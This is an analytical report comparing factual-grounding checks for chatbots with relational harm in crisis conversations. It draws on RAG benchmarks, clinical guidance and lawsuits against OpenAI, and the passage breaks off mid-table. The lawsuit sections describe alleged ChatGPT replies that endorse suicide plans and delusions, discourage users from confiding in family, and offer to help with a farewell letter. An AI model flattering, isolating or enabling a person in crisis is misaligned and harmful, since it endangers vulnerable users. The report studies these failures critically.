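# Factual grounding and relational harm in crisis conversations with chatbots

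## What factual grounding checks, and what a person in crisis needs

Factual grounding means ensuring that a chatbot's statements are based on identifiable sources and agree with them. Developers turned to it because language models hallucinate, which means they present false or unsupported statements as fact, as fluently as true ones. A wrong answer about a drug interaction can injure someone, so a system that answers from approved documents and cites them is an obvious safeguard.

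People also have crisis conversations with chatbots, in which they show acute distress, suicidal thoughts, delusional beliefs or an intention to harm themselves or others. False information can do damage in these conversations, but a chatbot can also hurt a person without stating anything false, for instance by applauding a dangerous plan or by becoming the only one they confide in. Relational harm is damage of this kind, which comes from how a chatbot treats a person and what role it takes in their life. People disagree about how much of it better sources could prevent.

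### How retrieval works

The standard way to ground a chatbot is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name and a design with two parts. A retriever takes the user's message $x$ and assigns probabilities $p(z|x)$ to passages $z$ in a document collection, keeping only the top few. A generator writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token, $p(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$, depends on the message, the passage and the reply so far. The 2020 design trained both parts together. Many later systems skip that training and add the retrieved text to the input of an ordinary model. Es, James and colleagues (2023) describe this approach in *Ragas* as working well.

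Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out a typical medical pipeline in full. They took 40,181 passages from the biomedical literature, cut them into 45,491 chunks and turned each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers that encodes its meaning. When a question arrives, the basic version of their system works like this:

1. The software turns the question into a list of numbers of the same kind.
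2. It picks the ten chunks whose numbers lie closest to those of the question.
3. It pastes the chunks, numbered, into the prompt ahead of the question.
4. The model writes an answer under instructions to use only these documents and to admit when they hold too little evidence.
5. The answer gives a document number after each claim, so that a reader can check it.

Retrieval made the answers much more relevant to the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bal and Puhan's relevance score was 0.29 without retrieved passages and between 0.66 and 0.70 with them, depending on the search method. The user's wording affects which passages the search retrieves, and the user's message stays in the prompt beside them. If someone asks for approval, the prompt contains both that request and the documents.

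### The grounding score

To test whether an answer sticks to its sources, Es and colleagues had one model break the answer into a set of short statements $S$ and then check each against the retrieved text. If $V$ is the set of supported statements, the score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Es and colleagues called this measure faithfulness, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now lists the same formula. The measure does well at the task it was designed for. When they compared pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, the answer with the higher score matched the human annotators' choice 95% of the time.

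A grounding score depends on what counts as a statement. Es and colleagues' prompt asks for at least one statement from every sentence, whatever the sentence's purpose. *VERISCORE* (2024) criticises earlier methods for extracting everything in this way, and scores only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) likewise asks an extractor to capture all the verifiable content of a text and nothing else. This practice continues in *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, which over-extracts candidate claims, discards any that are too vague to check or do not stand alone, and then has an AI agent check whether evidence supports each remaining claim. The usual score is therefore the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims.

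That is sensible for news and medicine, where an answer shouldn't fail because it opens with "good morning". But when a reply contains no checkable claim, both halves of the fraction are zero and it has no value, so the test's designer has to decide how to score the reply. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, made that decision explicit for Google DeepMind's benchmark of answers drawn from a supplied document. They count a response as accurate if every claim in it either has support in the prompt or needs none. Their judging instructions list opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers among the sentences that need no support, so a reply made up entirely of such sentences passes.

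Jacovi and colleagues added a check for empty answers. Three judge models also decide whether the response addresses the user's request, and a response that all three reject counts as inaccurate. This catches a summary of a financial report that gives no reasons for a fall in revenue when the user asked for them. It would not catch praise that the user asked for. The benchmark was not designed for that case. Its annotators had instructions to avoid prompts that depend on tone or an author's intent, and its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), kept the same prompts.

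Some tools are looser still. According to DeepEval's documentation, its *Faithfulness* metric counts a claim as truthful if it contradicts nothing in the retrieved text, though the same page elsewhere describes a stricter rule that requires claims to have support. Bal and Puhan used this metric and, as a baseline, ran their system once with no retrieved passages. The baseline scored 0.978 for faithfulness, while all five versions with sources scored about 0.90. They explain that the baseline scored higher because it had no retrieved text to contradict.

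Much of a crisis conversation can consist of sentences that these tests don't score. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) ran simulated patients against mental-health chatbots. In one transcript, the user finally says they see no point in continuing, and the chatbot replies that it hears the hopelessness and that the exhaustion is valid. No document could support or refute that reply. The reply also doesn't ask about the user's safety or mention help, but neither omission would lower a grounding score, because the denominator counts only the claims a reply makes.

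### What a helper does

Guidance for human helpers starts with checking whether the person is in danger. The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) of 988, the American crisis line, requires counsellors to ask everyone who makes contact whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. It recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text chat. The counsellor then listens, asks for any missing information and works out a safety plan with the person. The plan covers warning signs, ways of coping, making their surroundings safer, and the friends, relatives and professionals they can turn to. Sending emergency services against someone's will is a last resort.

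Advice to the general public is similar. The National Institute of Mental Health's *5 Action Steps to Help Someone Having Thoughts of Suicide* (2024) tells people to ask about suicide, listen without judgment, help keep the person safe, connect them with a crisis line and with someone they trust, and stay in touch. It says studies have found that asking about suicide does not make suicidal thoughts more likely.

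Listening is harder when a person has delusions, because a helper can go wrong either by arguing or by agreeing. Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded five psychiatrists at a hospital in Rome meeting 14 newly admitted patients. In 127 of the 296 passages about delusions, the psychiatrists tried to draw out what the patient believed. In another 117, they questioned the belief by challenging it or offering other explanations, which sometimes put patients on the defensive. The remaining 52 dealt with the belief's impact, including the emotions around it and what it had led the patient to do. The sample is small, and the researchers did not measure which approach helped.

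Clinicians distinguish emotional validation, which acknowledges that a person's feelings are real and understandable, from belief validation, which endorses the belief or plan the person has attached to those feelings. If someone thinks the neighbours are poisoning the water, a helper who says "That sounds frightening, and you haven't slept" validates the emotion, while one who says "you're right not to trust them" validates the belief. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) uses the clinical term non-collusive empathy for validating the emotion without the belief. The helper acknowledges the experience without agreeing with the delusion, and steers the person toward coping, safety and professional support. The same practice applies when the person has a harmful plan.

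Much of this guidance rests on agreement among experts. For *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* (2021), Cottrill, Bond and colleagues put 515 statements to a panel of professionals and a panel of patients and carers, and kept the 325 that at least 80% of each panel endorsed. The resulting guidelines are meant to help friends and family get the person to professional help. A general-purpose chatbot's role is closer to theirs than to a psychiatrist's.

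### The forms of relational harm

Judged against that guidance, a chatbot can cause relational harm in five main ways. It may endorse a dangerous plan, or it may agree with a delusion. It may foster dependence through a show of intimacy, so that the person relies on it in place of other people. It may isolate them, for example by taking their side against their family. Or it may fail to make a safety intervention, a reply that points the user toward professional, medical or personal support. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter their users, contributes to several of these harms.

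Chandra and colleagues classify failures a little differently because they are interested in what builds up over a whole conversation. One of their six types is the validation spiral, in which a chatbot keeps affirming a person's hopelessness and never offers another way to see it or to cope. Each reply can look kind and appropriate on its own. Their category of harmful guidance, which includes recommending that someone stop treatment, can occur in a single reply.

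Relational harm and factual error can overlap. A chatbot that confirms a delusion has usually asserted something false, and one that gives out a disconnected helpline number has failed to direct someone to help because it got a fact wrong. Better sources are clearly useful in both cases.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that tomorrow they will stop their psychiatric medication all at once and cut off their family, who keep telling them to take it, and asks what it thinks. According to a leaflet the system retrieves, some people come off this medicine successfully, but nobody should stop suddenly or without the prescriber's help. The chatbot replies in four sentences. The first reports, with a citation, that some people stop successfully. The other three call the decision brave, tell the user that the chatbot is proud of them, and cheer them on for leaving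 behind people who hold them back.

The reply's one factual sentence is true but misleading, because it concerns people who stop, while the user means to stop overnight. A claim-by-claim check would still pass the sentence because it is in the leaflet. But the remark about people who hold the user back implies something about the family that no leaflet could confirm. A strict judge might mark that remark as unsupported, and under Jacovi and colleagues' rule one unsupported claim fails the whole response.

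A source-support test that counts only checkable claims, and treats that remark as opinion, gives a score of one out of one. The original method of Es and colleagues draws statements from every sentence, so it might give one out of four. But it would penalise sympathy as well as collusion, since it would also mark down a reply for saying "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting".

Judging the likely effect on the person requires a different measure. Aquilina and colleagues score replies from 0 (safest) to 2 on how far they confirm a delusion and how far they enable harm, and also score whether they contain a safety intervention. The user here has voiced no delusion, but the reply plausibly scores 2 for enabling harm and contains no safety intervention. The two parts of the plan also make each other worse, because if the user becomes ill after stopping, the people most likely to notice will be gone.

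In another reply based on the same leaflet, the chatbot acknowledges that the user sounds worn out by the medicine and the arguments at home, and asks what has brought this on and whether they have had thoughts of suicide. It cites the warning against stopping the medicine suddenly, suggests calling the prescriber before changing anything, and asks who could be around this week.

| | Reply that praises the plan | Reply that acknowledges the distress |
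|---|---|---|
| True claims, out of checkable claims | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Supported claims, out of checkable claims | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Harm enablement (0 to 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Safety intervention | No | Yes |
| Contact with other people | Encourages a break | Asks who can be there |

The last three rows are judgments about an invented case, not measurements. Still, both replies get the same grounding score, and the second relies on the leaflet at least as much as the first does.

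### The thesis and the opposing claim

This report tests the thesis that most reported harm in crisis conversations is relational, and that better sources reduce hallucination but would leave most of that harm in place.

The opposing claim is that reliable sources are enough, or nearly enough. *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026) comes close to this view, presenting a counselling system built on retrieved clinical guidelines as a viable foundation for safe psychological support. But the system also has a filter that answers apparent emergencies with a prewritten message, and in the paper's tests most of the gain in safety came from that filter.

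The claim still has much in its favor. Clinical guidance is text, so a developer can add a crisis line's policy to the document collection as easily as a drug leaflet. A model with that policy in its context has instructions to ask about danger and involve other people. A delusion is a false belief, so requiring a model to assert only what its sources support discourages it from confirming one. Citations also give the user something to check outside the conversation or show to a relative or doctor.

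The disagreement is about what happens once the right document is in the prompt. The opposing claim holds only if the model acts on that document while a distressed person presses it to agree, and the person takes some notice. In the medication example, the warning was in the document, one sentence away from the one the chatbot cited.

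## What the records of real cases show

The most detailed public records of crisis conversations that ended badly come from lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Lawyers for survivors and bereaved families quote the chats at length, so readers can consider whether a check against sources would have stopped each message.

The litigation has grown quickly. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported seven suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases to handle them together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the suit of Allan Brooks, who survived a delusion about mathematics. By 1 December 2026 the number had reached 33 (Focal News,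 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Florida sued separately in June and eight more state attorneys general did so in October, so nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

A central question before Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the coordinated suits, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. As of December 2026, no trial in these cases is known to have begun, and the plaintiffs' accounts of what ChatGPT wrote remain allegations.

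### Five kinds of message

The messages the plaintiffs object to fall into five kinds, and a single reply can contain several. The usual source check scores only checkable claims, while a strict one fails any unsupported sentence.

| Kind of message | Usual check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | Catches it if the documents cover the point | Catches it |
| Accurate information that helps a dangerous plan | Passes it | Passes it if the documents contain it |
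| Endorsement of a belief or plan | Mostly skips it as opinion | Flags it, along with ordinary sympathy |
| Discouragement of other relationships | Mostly skips it as opinion or advice | Flags it, along with a suggestion to trust the same people |
| Missing or ineffective referral to help | Has nothing to score, though it can correct a wrong phone number | The same |

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the chats when they searched his devices after his death, and they sued in August 2025. According to their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), he went from asking about homework to confiding about anxiety and then to discussing suicide, and by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day.

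The complaint alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates the probability that a message contains self-harm content, flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although its meaning was plain from the earlier chats.

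If these figures are right, OpenAI's software detected signs of danger for months. But the comparison between 213 and 1,275 is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT's replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

Many of the alleged replies contain accurate information that helped a dangerous plan. Adam asked about ways to die, and ChatGPT allegedly answered in technical detail. The Raines object to these answers because they could be used by a boy who, they say, ChatGPT knew was suicidal. They don't claim that the answers were factually wrong. One alleged answer referred to forensic studies. If it matched those studies, a source check would have passed it, and a better retriever might have found more of them.

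Grounding could still have helped here through the choice of documents. A system restricted to clinical guidance, and told to decline questions the guidance doesn't cover, would have had no basis for the answer. This is an advantage of a small, closed collection over a chatbot that can draw on everything it has learned. But the protection would come from limiting the subject matter, and a developer could forbid the same subjects without retrieval.

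According to the complaint, ChatGPT came to endorse Adam's suicidal thinking gradually. In December 2024 Adam wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT allegedly validated his feelings, telling him that he was not alone and had no reason to feel ashamed, and added that many anxious people find solace in imagining a way out. That last claim may well be true, and a psychology paper might support it, but it presents the thought as a normal comfort when a crisis counsellor would have asked about his safety. By April, the complaint alleges, ChatGPT was endorsing the plan itself. It called his description of his death coherent, told him that his preferred date made complete sense, and offered to help him write a farewell letter to his parents. The usual check of factual claims against sources would find little or nothing to score in those replies.

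The Raines also allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam's contact with his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it allegedly told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to. It offered to think through who might be safest to talk to, but in the same message it offered to keep the matter between the two of them.

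Retrieved guidance might have made a difference to the advice about his mother. The National Institute of Mental Health's steps for helpers include involving someone the person trusts, so a checker that looked for contradictions with those steps could have flagged the advice. To do so, it would have had to treat advice as a claim and count his mother as someone he could trust. The remark about his brother is harder to catch because it may have been true. Adam had told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his attempts.

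According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its answers, and when Adam said he would die that night, it gently suggested reaching out. Once it resisted a request and gave crisis resources, but then complied when he offered another reason for asking. After his third reported attempt, it warned him that he was in serious medical danger even if he felt well, and suggested medical attention. That warning would have passed a source check, but a few hours later ChatGPT advised him not to confide in his mother.

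In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people he turned to for help had ignored him. It accused him of breaking its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid using the service for self-harm. OpenAI objected that the family had quoted parts of the chats without enough context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

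The two sides disagree more about what caused the death than about whether ChatGPT gave referrals. The complaint quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's point about his history. But the main allegation is that ChatGPT kept helping after it made referrals, and that could be true even if it made 100 of them. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the family sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Adam's parents have asked for a jury trial.

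### The suits of 2026

A referral also does less good if the chatbot then agrees that it is useless. Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI on 11 June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. According to *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the suit says that ChatGPT told Alice to contact a crisis line or emergency services, and suggested a crisis line again after she disclosed a suicide attempt. She replied that crisis lines were not helpful, and ChatGPT allegedly echoed her. The suit also accuses ChatGPT of criticising her partner, validating her suicidal thoughts and urging her to keep talking to it.

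A source check might have caught the remark about crisis lines, depending on its wording. "Crisis lines don't help" is a general claim that a checker could compare with research on what happens to callers. "I'm sorry they haven't helped you" only repeats what Alice said about her own experience, so it would pass. The two sentences may have much the same effect on a person who has just refused a referral.

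Carrier wants the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically and display warnings. In *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2026), her lawyers object in particular to the lack of warnings about psychological dependence. Neither measure would make ChatGPT's answers more accurate. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, said that the version Alice used is no longer available, and pointed to improvements it has made with mental health experts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the suit is one of a dozen that a single group of lawyers filed before October 2026, many of which are now part of the coordinated proceeding.

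In the Alabama case, the alleged harm centres on a religious delusion. Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant and mother, started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for tasks such as emails and expenses, and died in June 2025. Her family filed suit in California in June 2026, and the suit became public in July. AL.com's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026) reports the lawyers' allegations that ChatGPT convinced her that she was a prophet, compiled her prophecies into religious texts and isolated her from other people. The lawyers also allege that it persuaded her that she had to die to fulfil her destiny, and promised that her soul was safe within its system and that she would return. OpenAI did not reply to a request for comment from Dupré (2026), who covered the suit for Futurism, and the public reports include no court response from the company.

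The usual check might well have skipped the alleged talk of prophecy, since evidence can hardly establish who is a prophet. But the promise about her soul includes a claim about a computer system. OpenAI's technical documents would not support that claim, so a checker that took the promise literally could have rejected it. The rest of the alleged story about her destiny would have remained.

Austin Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, sued in January 2026 after he died at 40. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, draws on her 59-page complaint and on interviews with his former partner, Megan Jones. The chats show how an intimate role can develop with little factual content. In 2024 Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what would happen, and it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025 it answered the same words with "I love you too". The two had nicknames for each other, and ChatGPT called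 itself his digital father several times.

One reply that Cole quotes is hard to classify. Gordon wrote that he wanted Jones back and knew it was probably a bad idea. ChatGPT agreed that it was a bad idea for the moment, told him he was not a bad person for wishing otherwise, and promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did. A friend might give the same advice about a recent break-up, but the reply could also count as discouraging a relationship, since it invited him to keep returning to the chatbot. A reader could not tell which it was without knowing what Gordon's life was like at the time, and no collection of documents would contain that. In September, Cole still described the case as a suit against OpenAI, and no court decision on its allegations is known.

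Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that represents many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits with co-counsel on 14 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Focal News reports that the suit also accuses ChatGPT of romanticising the deaths of ancient Stoics and of not ending the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. ChatGPT also allegedly agreed to schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

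Histories of philosophy could support much of what a chatbot might tell a teenager about the Stoics, so the usual check would flag little of it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the earlier suits, in February 2026. Mathias's last conversations took place in April, so GPT-4o can hardly account for them. His father's suit is now one of the 33 in the coordinated proceeding.

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works also sued in October. Tech Justice Law says that months of conversations with ChatGPT brought on psychosis in each of them and that both are now recovering. It says Hill longed to communicate with someone who had died, and Works wanted an authoritative source of information. At the time of filing, Tech Justice Law expected their cases and that of the fourth plaintiff, James Gates, to join the coordinated proceeding.

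### Cases that turn on a wrong answer

Other suits against OpenAI centre on alleged factual errors. Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT kept him away from hospital while he developed life-threatening blood clots, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. Samuel Nelson's family say that he followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing substances before an overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes their side's accusation that the chatbot gave him false information. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

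Grounding addresses a real problem, and better sources would plausibly have helped most in these cases. Drug leaflets and emergency guidelines cover such questions, and a system that quoted them accurately would have advised each of these people to see a doctor. The state attorneys general also list dangerous medical advice among the harms they allege.

Still, an appeal for medical help differs from most of the conversations in the other suits. Winters, Nelson and the woman with epilepsy sought or received practical advice that existing documents could have corrected. But Winters's lawyers say that ChatGPT used his faith and trust against him. If they are right, the relationship made him more willing to accept the bad advice, and correct advice would have had to overcome the same trust to get him to hospital.

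### How much the complaints prove

A complaint presents one side's case, and its lawyers choose the quotations. In the Raine complaint, the lawyers shorten many of ChatGPT's replies with ellipses, and at one point they replace a reply with a bracketed note that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources. Readers can't judge how clear or insistent that referral was. Comparing good replies with bad ones would require the full transcripts.

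Details also change in press coverage. The Reuters report says that Alice Carrier told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* gives the figure in her mother's lawsuit as about 41. Both statements can be true, but they give readers very different impressions of the record.

Causation is even harder to establish, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are already in distress, so a decline during months of use doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. The plaintiffs in the Habib case try to address this by saying that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Even if that is true, it doesn't show what he would have read or thought without ChatGPT. Court rulings have so far done little to settle such questions.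 In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. But The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the argument the judge rejected was that the family had a separate suit in a state court.

Product liability law may also affect which messages a complaint emphasises. The families have to show a defect in ChatGPT's design, and they point to design choices that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. That gives their lawyers more reason to quote expressions of love and loyalty than to dwell on an isolated factual mistake. Relational harm could therefore make up a larger share of the harm described in these complaints than of the harm chatbots do.

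Conversations that ended well don't lead to lawsuits. People who called a crisis line at ChatGPT's suggestion have no reason to sue, and neither do people who felt better after talking to the chatbot. So nobody can calculate from the lawsuits how often ChatGPT's replies hurt people or whether it does more harm than good.

In Raine, OpenAI publicly objected that the quotations lacked context, not that the lawyers had invented them. If the quotations in the complaints are genuine, ChatGPT has endorsed the plans of users in crisis, discouraged contact with relatives and undercut its own referrals. In the cases about suicide and delusion, most of the messages at issue would pass the usual source check or fall outside it. This supports the thesis about reported harm but doesn't show how common such messages are.

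### Are relational harms hidden falsehoods?

A defender of accuracy can object to the sorting on the grounds that many relational harms are factual errors about people. Dupré's headline quotes ChatGPT as telling Madison "You are not delusional". If she was delusional, that was a serious false statement about her. The same goes for telling someone that nobody else understands them, or that a relative doesn't care. On this view, a chatbot that stated only what was true would not cause these harms.

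The objection is correct about the sentence to Madison, which is not an isolated example. *Lawsuit* (Farivar, 2026) describes the suit of Darian DeCruise, a student who says ChatGPT convinced him he was an oracle and pushed him into psychosis. ChatGPT allegedly told him, too, that he was not delusional, and did not refer him to medical help. Any reasonable standard of honesty would forbid a chatbot to give that assurance without good grounds.

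But such a standard is much broader than factual grounding, because no document in an ordinary collection describes Madison's state of mind. A strict check would therefore reject both "You are not delusional" and "I'm worried that you may be unwell" as unsupported. A looser tool such as DeepEval's could accept both. Neither would distinguish the first sentence, which is dangerous, from the second, which is helpful.

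Soelberg's case shows why adding documents wouldn't solve this. The estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The chats made public so far are incomplete, but in them the chatbot affirmed beliefs about his home and his mother that no reference work could confirm or refute. A psychiatrist would have had to listen to him, ask how he had reached his conclusions and notice what didn't fit.

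Judging a person honestly means saying only what the whole conversation gives good reason to believe, and admitting doubt about the rest. Sources can help. For example, a model can learn what to look for from a clinical guideline that lists the signs of psychosis. But it still has to recognise those signs in what the user has written, perhaps over several months, and say so even when the user wants to hear the opposite.

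A chatbot that met this standard would avoid much of what the plaintiffs allege. It would not tell Madison that her soul was safe in its system. Adam Raine once tried to let his mother see a sign of an attempt, and she said nothing. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this was proof that his pain was invisible to her. An honest reply would have said that she might not have noticed, and that he could tell her. The objection succeeds to this extent, and it gives developers a good reason to train models to be honest about people as well as facts.

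Some of the alleged messages would remain harmful even then, because they were true. Adam's brother may have known only what Adam let him see. Many anxious people may find comfort in the thought of a way out, and technical answers can be correct in every detail. The remark about the brother was arguably misleading, since it suggested that he would care less if he knew more. A strict standard of honesty would rule out that suggestion, but not the technical answers, because they misled nobody.

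Other messages made no claim that could be true or false. They included an offer to help write a farewell letter and a request that a boy hide evidence that might lead someone to stop him. ChatGPT also promised that Gordon could go on talking to it, and OpenAI could largely keep that promise. When a chatbot fails to mention help at all, there is no statement to assess. A developer could broaden "accuracy" to cover these cases by requiring a chatbot to give each person whatever a full and caring understanding of their situation would call for. The developer would still have to work out what such care requires when, as in the Habib case, a teenager asks a chatbot to schedule posts for after his death.

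## What retrieval improves in mental-health chatbots, and what it makes worse

Researchers can test how retrieval changes a chatbot's replies by giving a model the same message twice, once with retrieved documents and once without. Court complaints don't allow this comparison because they can quote only what the chatbot actually wrote. Researchers have tested three tasks this way: recognising that a message signals risk, writing a supportive reply, and refusing a dangerous request. Retrieval has helped most with recognising risk and done the most damage to refusals.

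### Recognising risk

The best results for retrieval come from Wysa, a company whose chatbot offers techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, gave six language models 1,680 test messages, some from real conversations and some that Wysa had generated from real ones. Each model sorted every message into one of seven categories: illegal activity, harm towards others, abuse of a child, panic attack, trauma, prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate the chatbot) or no risk. Wysa's therapists had already labelled the messages, so the researchers could count the errors.

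| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 72.7% | 535 | 124 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 79.2% | 212 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 82.6% | 184 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 82.0% | 154 | 88 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 80.1% | 114 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | 172 | 189 |

To judge whether a gain could be luck, Gupta and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the messages where the two runs disagree. If retrieval corrects $c$ errors and introduces $b$ new ones, the test computes

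$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If retrieval had no effect on accuracy, a test statistic above about 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The statistic is 256 for GPT-4.1 nano, 3.6 for GPT-5 mini and 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so retrieval made no reliable difference to the accuracy of the last two models.

Some of the improvements were large. Without retrieval, GPT-4.1 nano recognised only 4 of the 148 messages about child abuse and labelled almost all the others "no risk". With retrieval, it recognised 74. Its recognition of panic attacks rose from 16.3% to 73.6%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, rose from 30% to 62%. These gains matter because a product that starts its emergency procedure only after detecting a risk won't start it for a person whose message it misreads. Retrieval plausibly makes that failure less common.

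The retrieved material was a set of other messages that clinicians had already labelled, not a clinical guideline or reference work. When a new message came in, the system could look up similar ones and show the model how a clinician had classified them. This is a sensible use of retrieval but not quite factual grounding, since the model had no factual statements to check against a source. The method's success probably depends on how closely new messages resemble the stored ones. The test messages and the stored examples came from the same data, although the researchers removed near-duplicates.

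Retrieval also caused more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 9.9% of harmless messages on its own and 24.8% with retrieval. With retrieval, it caught many more panic attacks, but only 63.5% of the messages it labeled as panic attacks really described one, down from 90.7%.

Gupta and colleagues accept this trade-off because missing an emergency is worse than raising a needless alarm. That is a reasonable principle for screening, but the harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next, which their paper describes in two ways. In the abstract, flagged cases go to additional review, but in the discussion, a flag automatically redirects the user to helplines. A needless redirect interrupts a person who may only have wanted to talk, whereas a review just takes a little of someone's time.

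A more serious gap for crisis conversations is that the study's published table of seven risks has no category for suicide or self-harm, although the abstract gives self-harm as an example. The results therefore can't show whether retrieval would help a model recognise a suicidal message. The researchers also didn't test replies. They suggest that a system could retrieve a response script or checklist once it detects a possible crisis. This is a good idea, but classifying a message correctly doesn't guarantee a good reply. All five authors work for Wysa, and they tested one part of its product without the rule-based filters or human review.

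Extra text in a prompt can also cause a model to misinterpret what a person says. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) had 11 models follow written guidance to score interview transcripts for early signs of psychosis. Two experts checked a tenth of the best model's summaries. More than nine in ten were fully accurate, but 2.7% contained invented details that affected the scores. Usually the model had used wording from the guidance to report that an experience was distressing or disrupted daily life when the person had not said so. The guidance was part of the instructions rather than retrieved, but retrieved text also enters the prompt and could cause the same mistake.

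### Writing the reply

The clearest test of what retrieval adds to a reply comes from *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling*, the preprint that comes close to claiming that reliable sources are enough. Its system handles a message in stages:

1. A router classifies the message using keywords, its similarity to stored examples of crises, and fixed rules.
2. If the router detects a crisis, the system sends a prewritten message with emergency contacts, and the language model takes no part.
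3. Otherwise, a retriever fetches passages from clinical guidelines and therapy manuals.
4. A dialogue manager decides whether the reply should reflect the person's feelings, validate their experience or ask a question.
5. The language model writes the reply within those limits.

The test used 783 scenarios from English-language counselling sites and 1,112 Chinese therapy scenarios. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for empathy, safety and clinical fidelity (how well it followed accepted practice and avoided unsupported claims). The researchers then removed parts of the system and tested it again.

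| Version of the system | Empathy | Clinical fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
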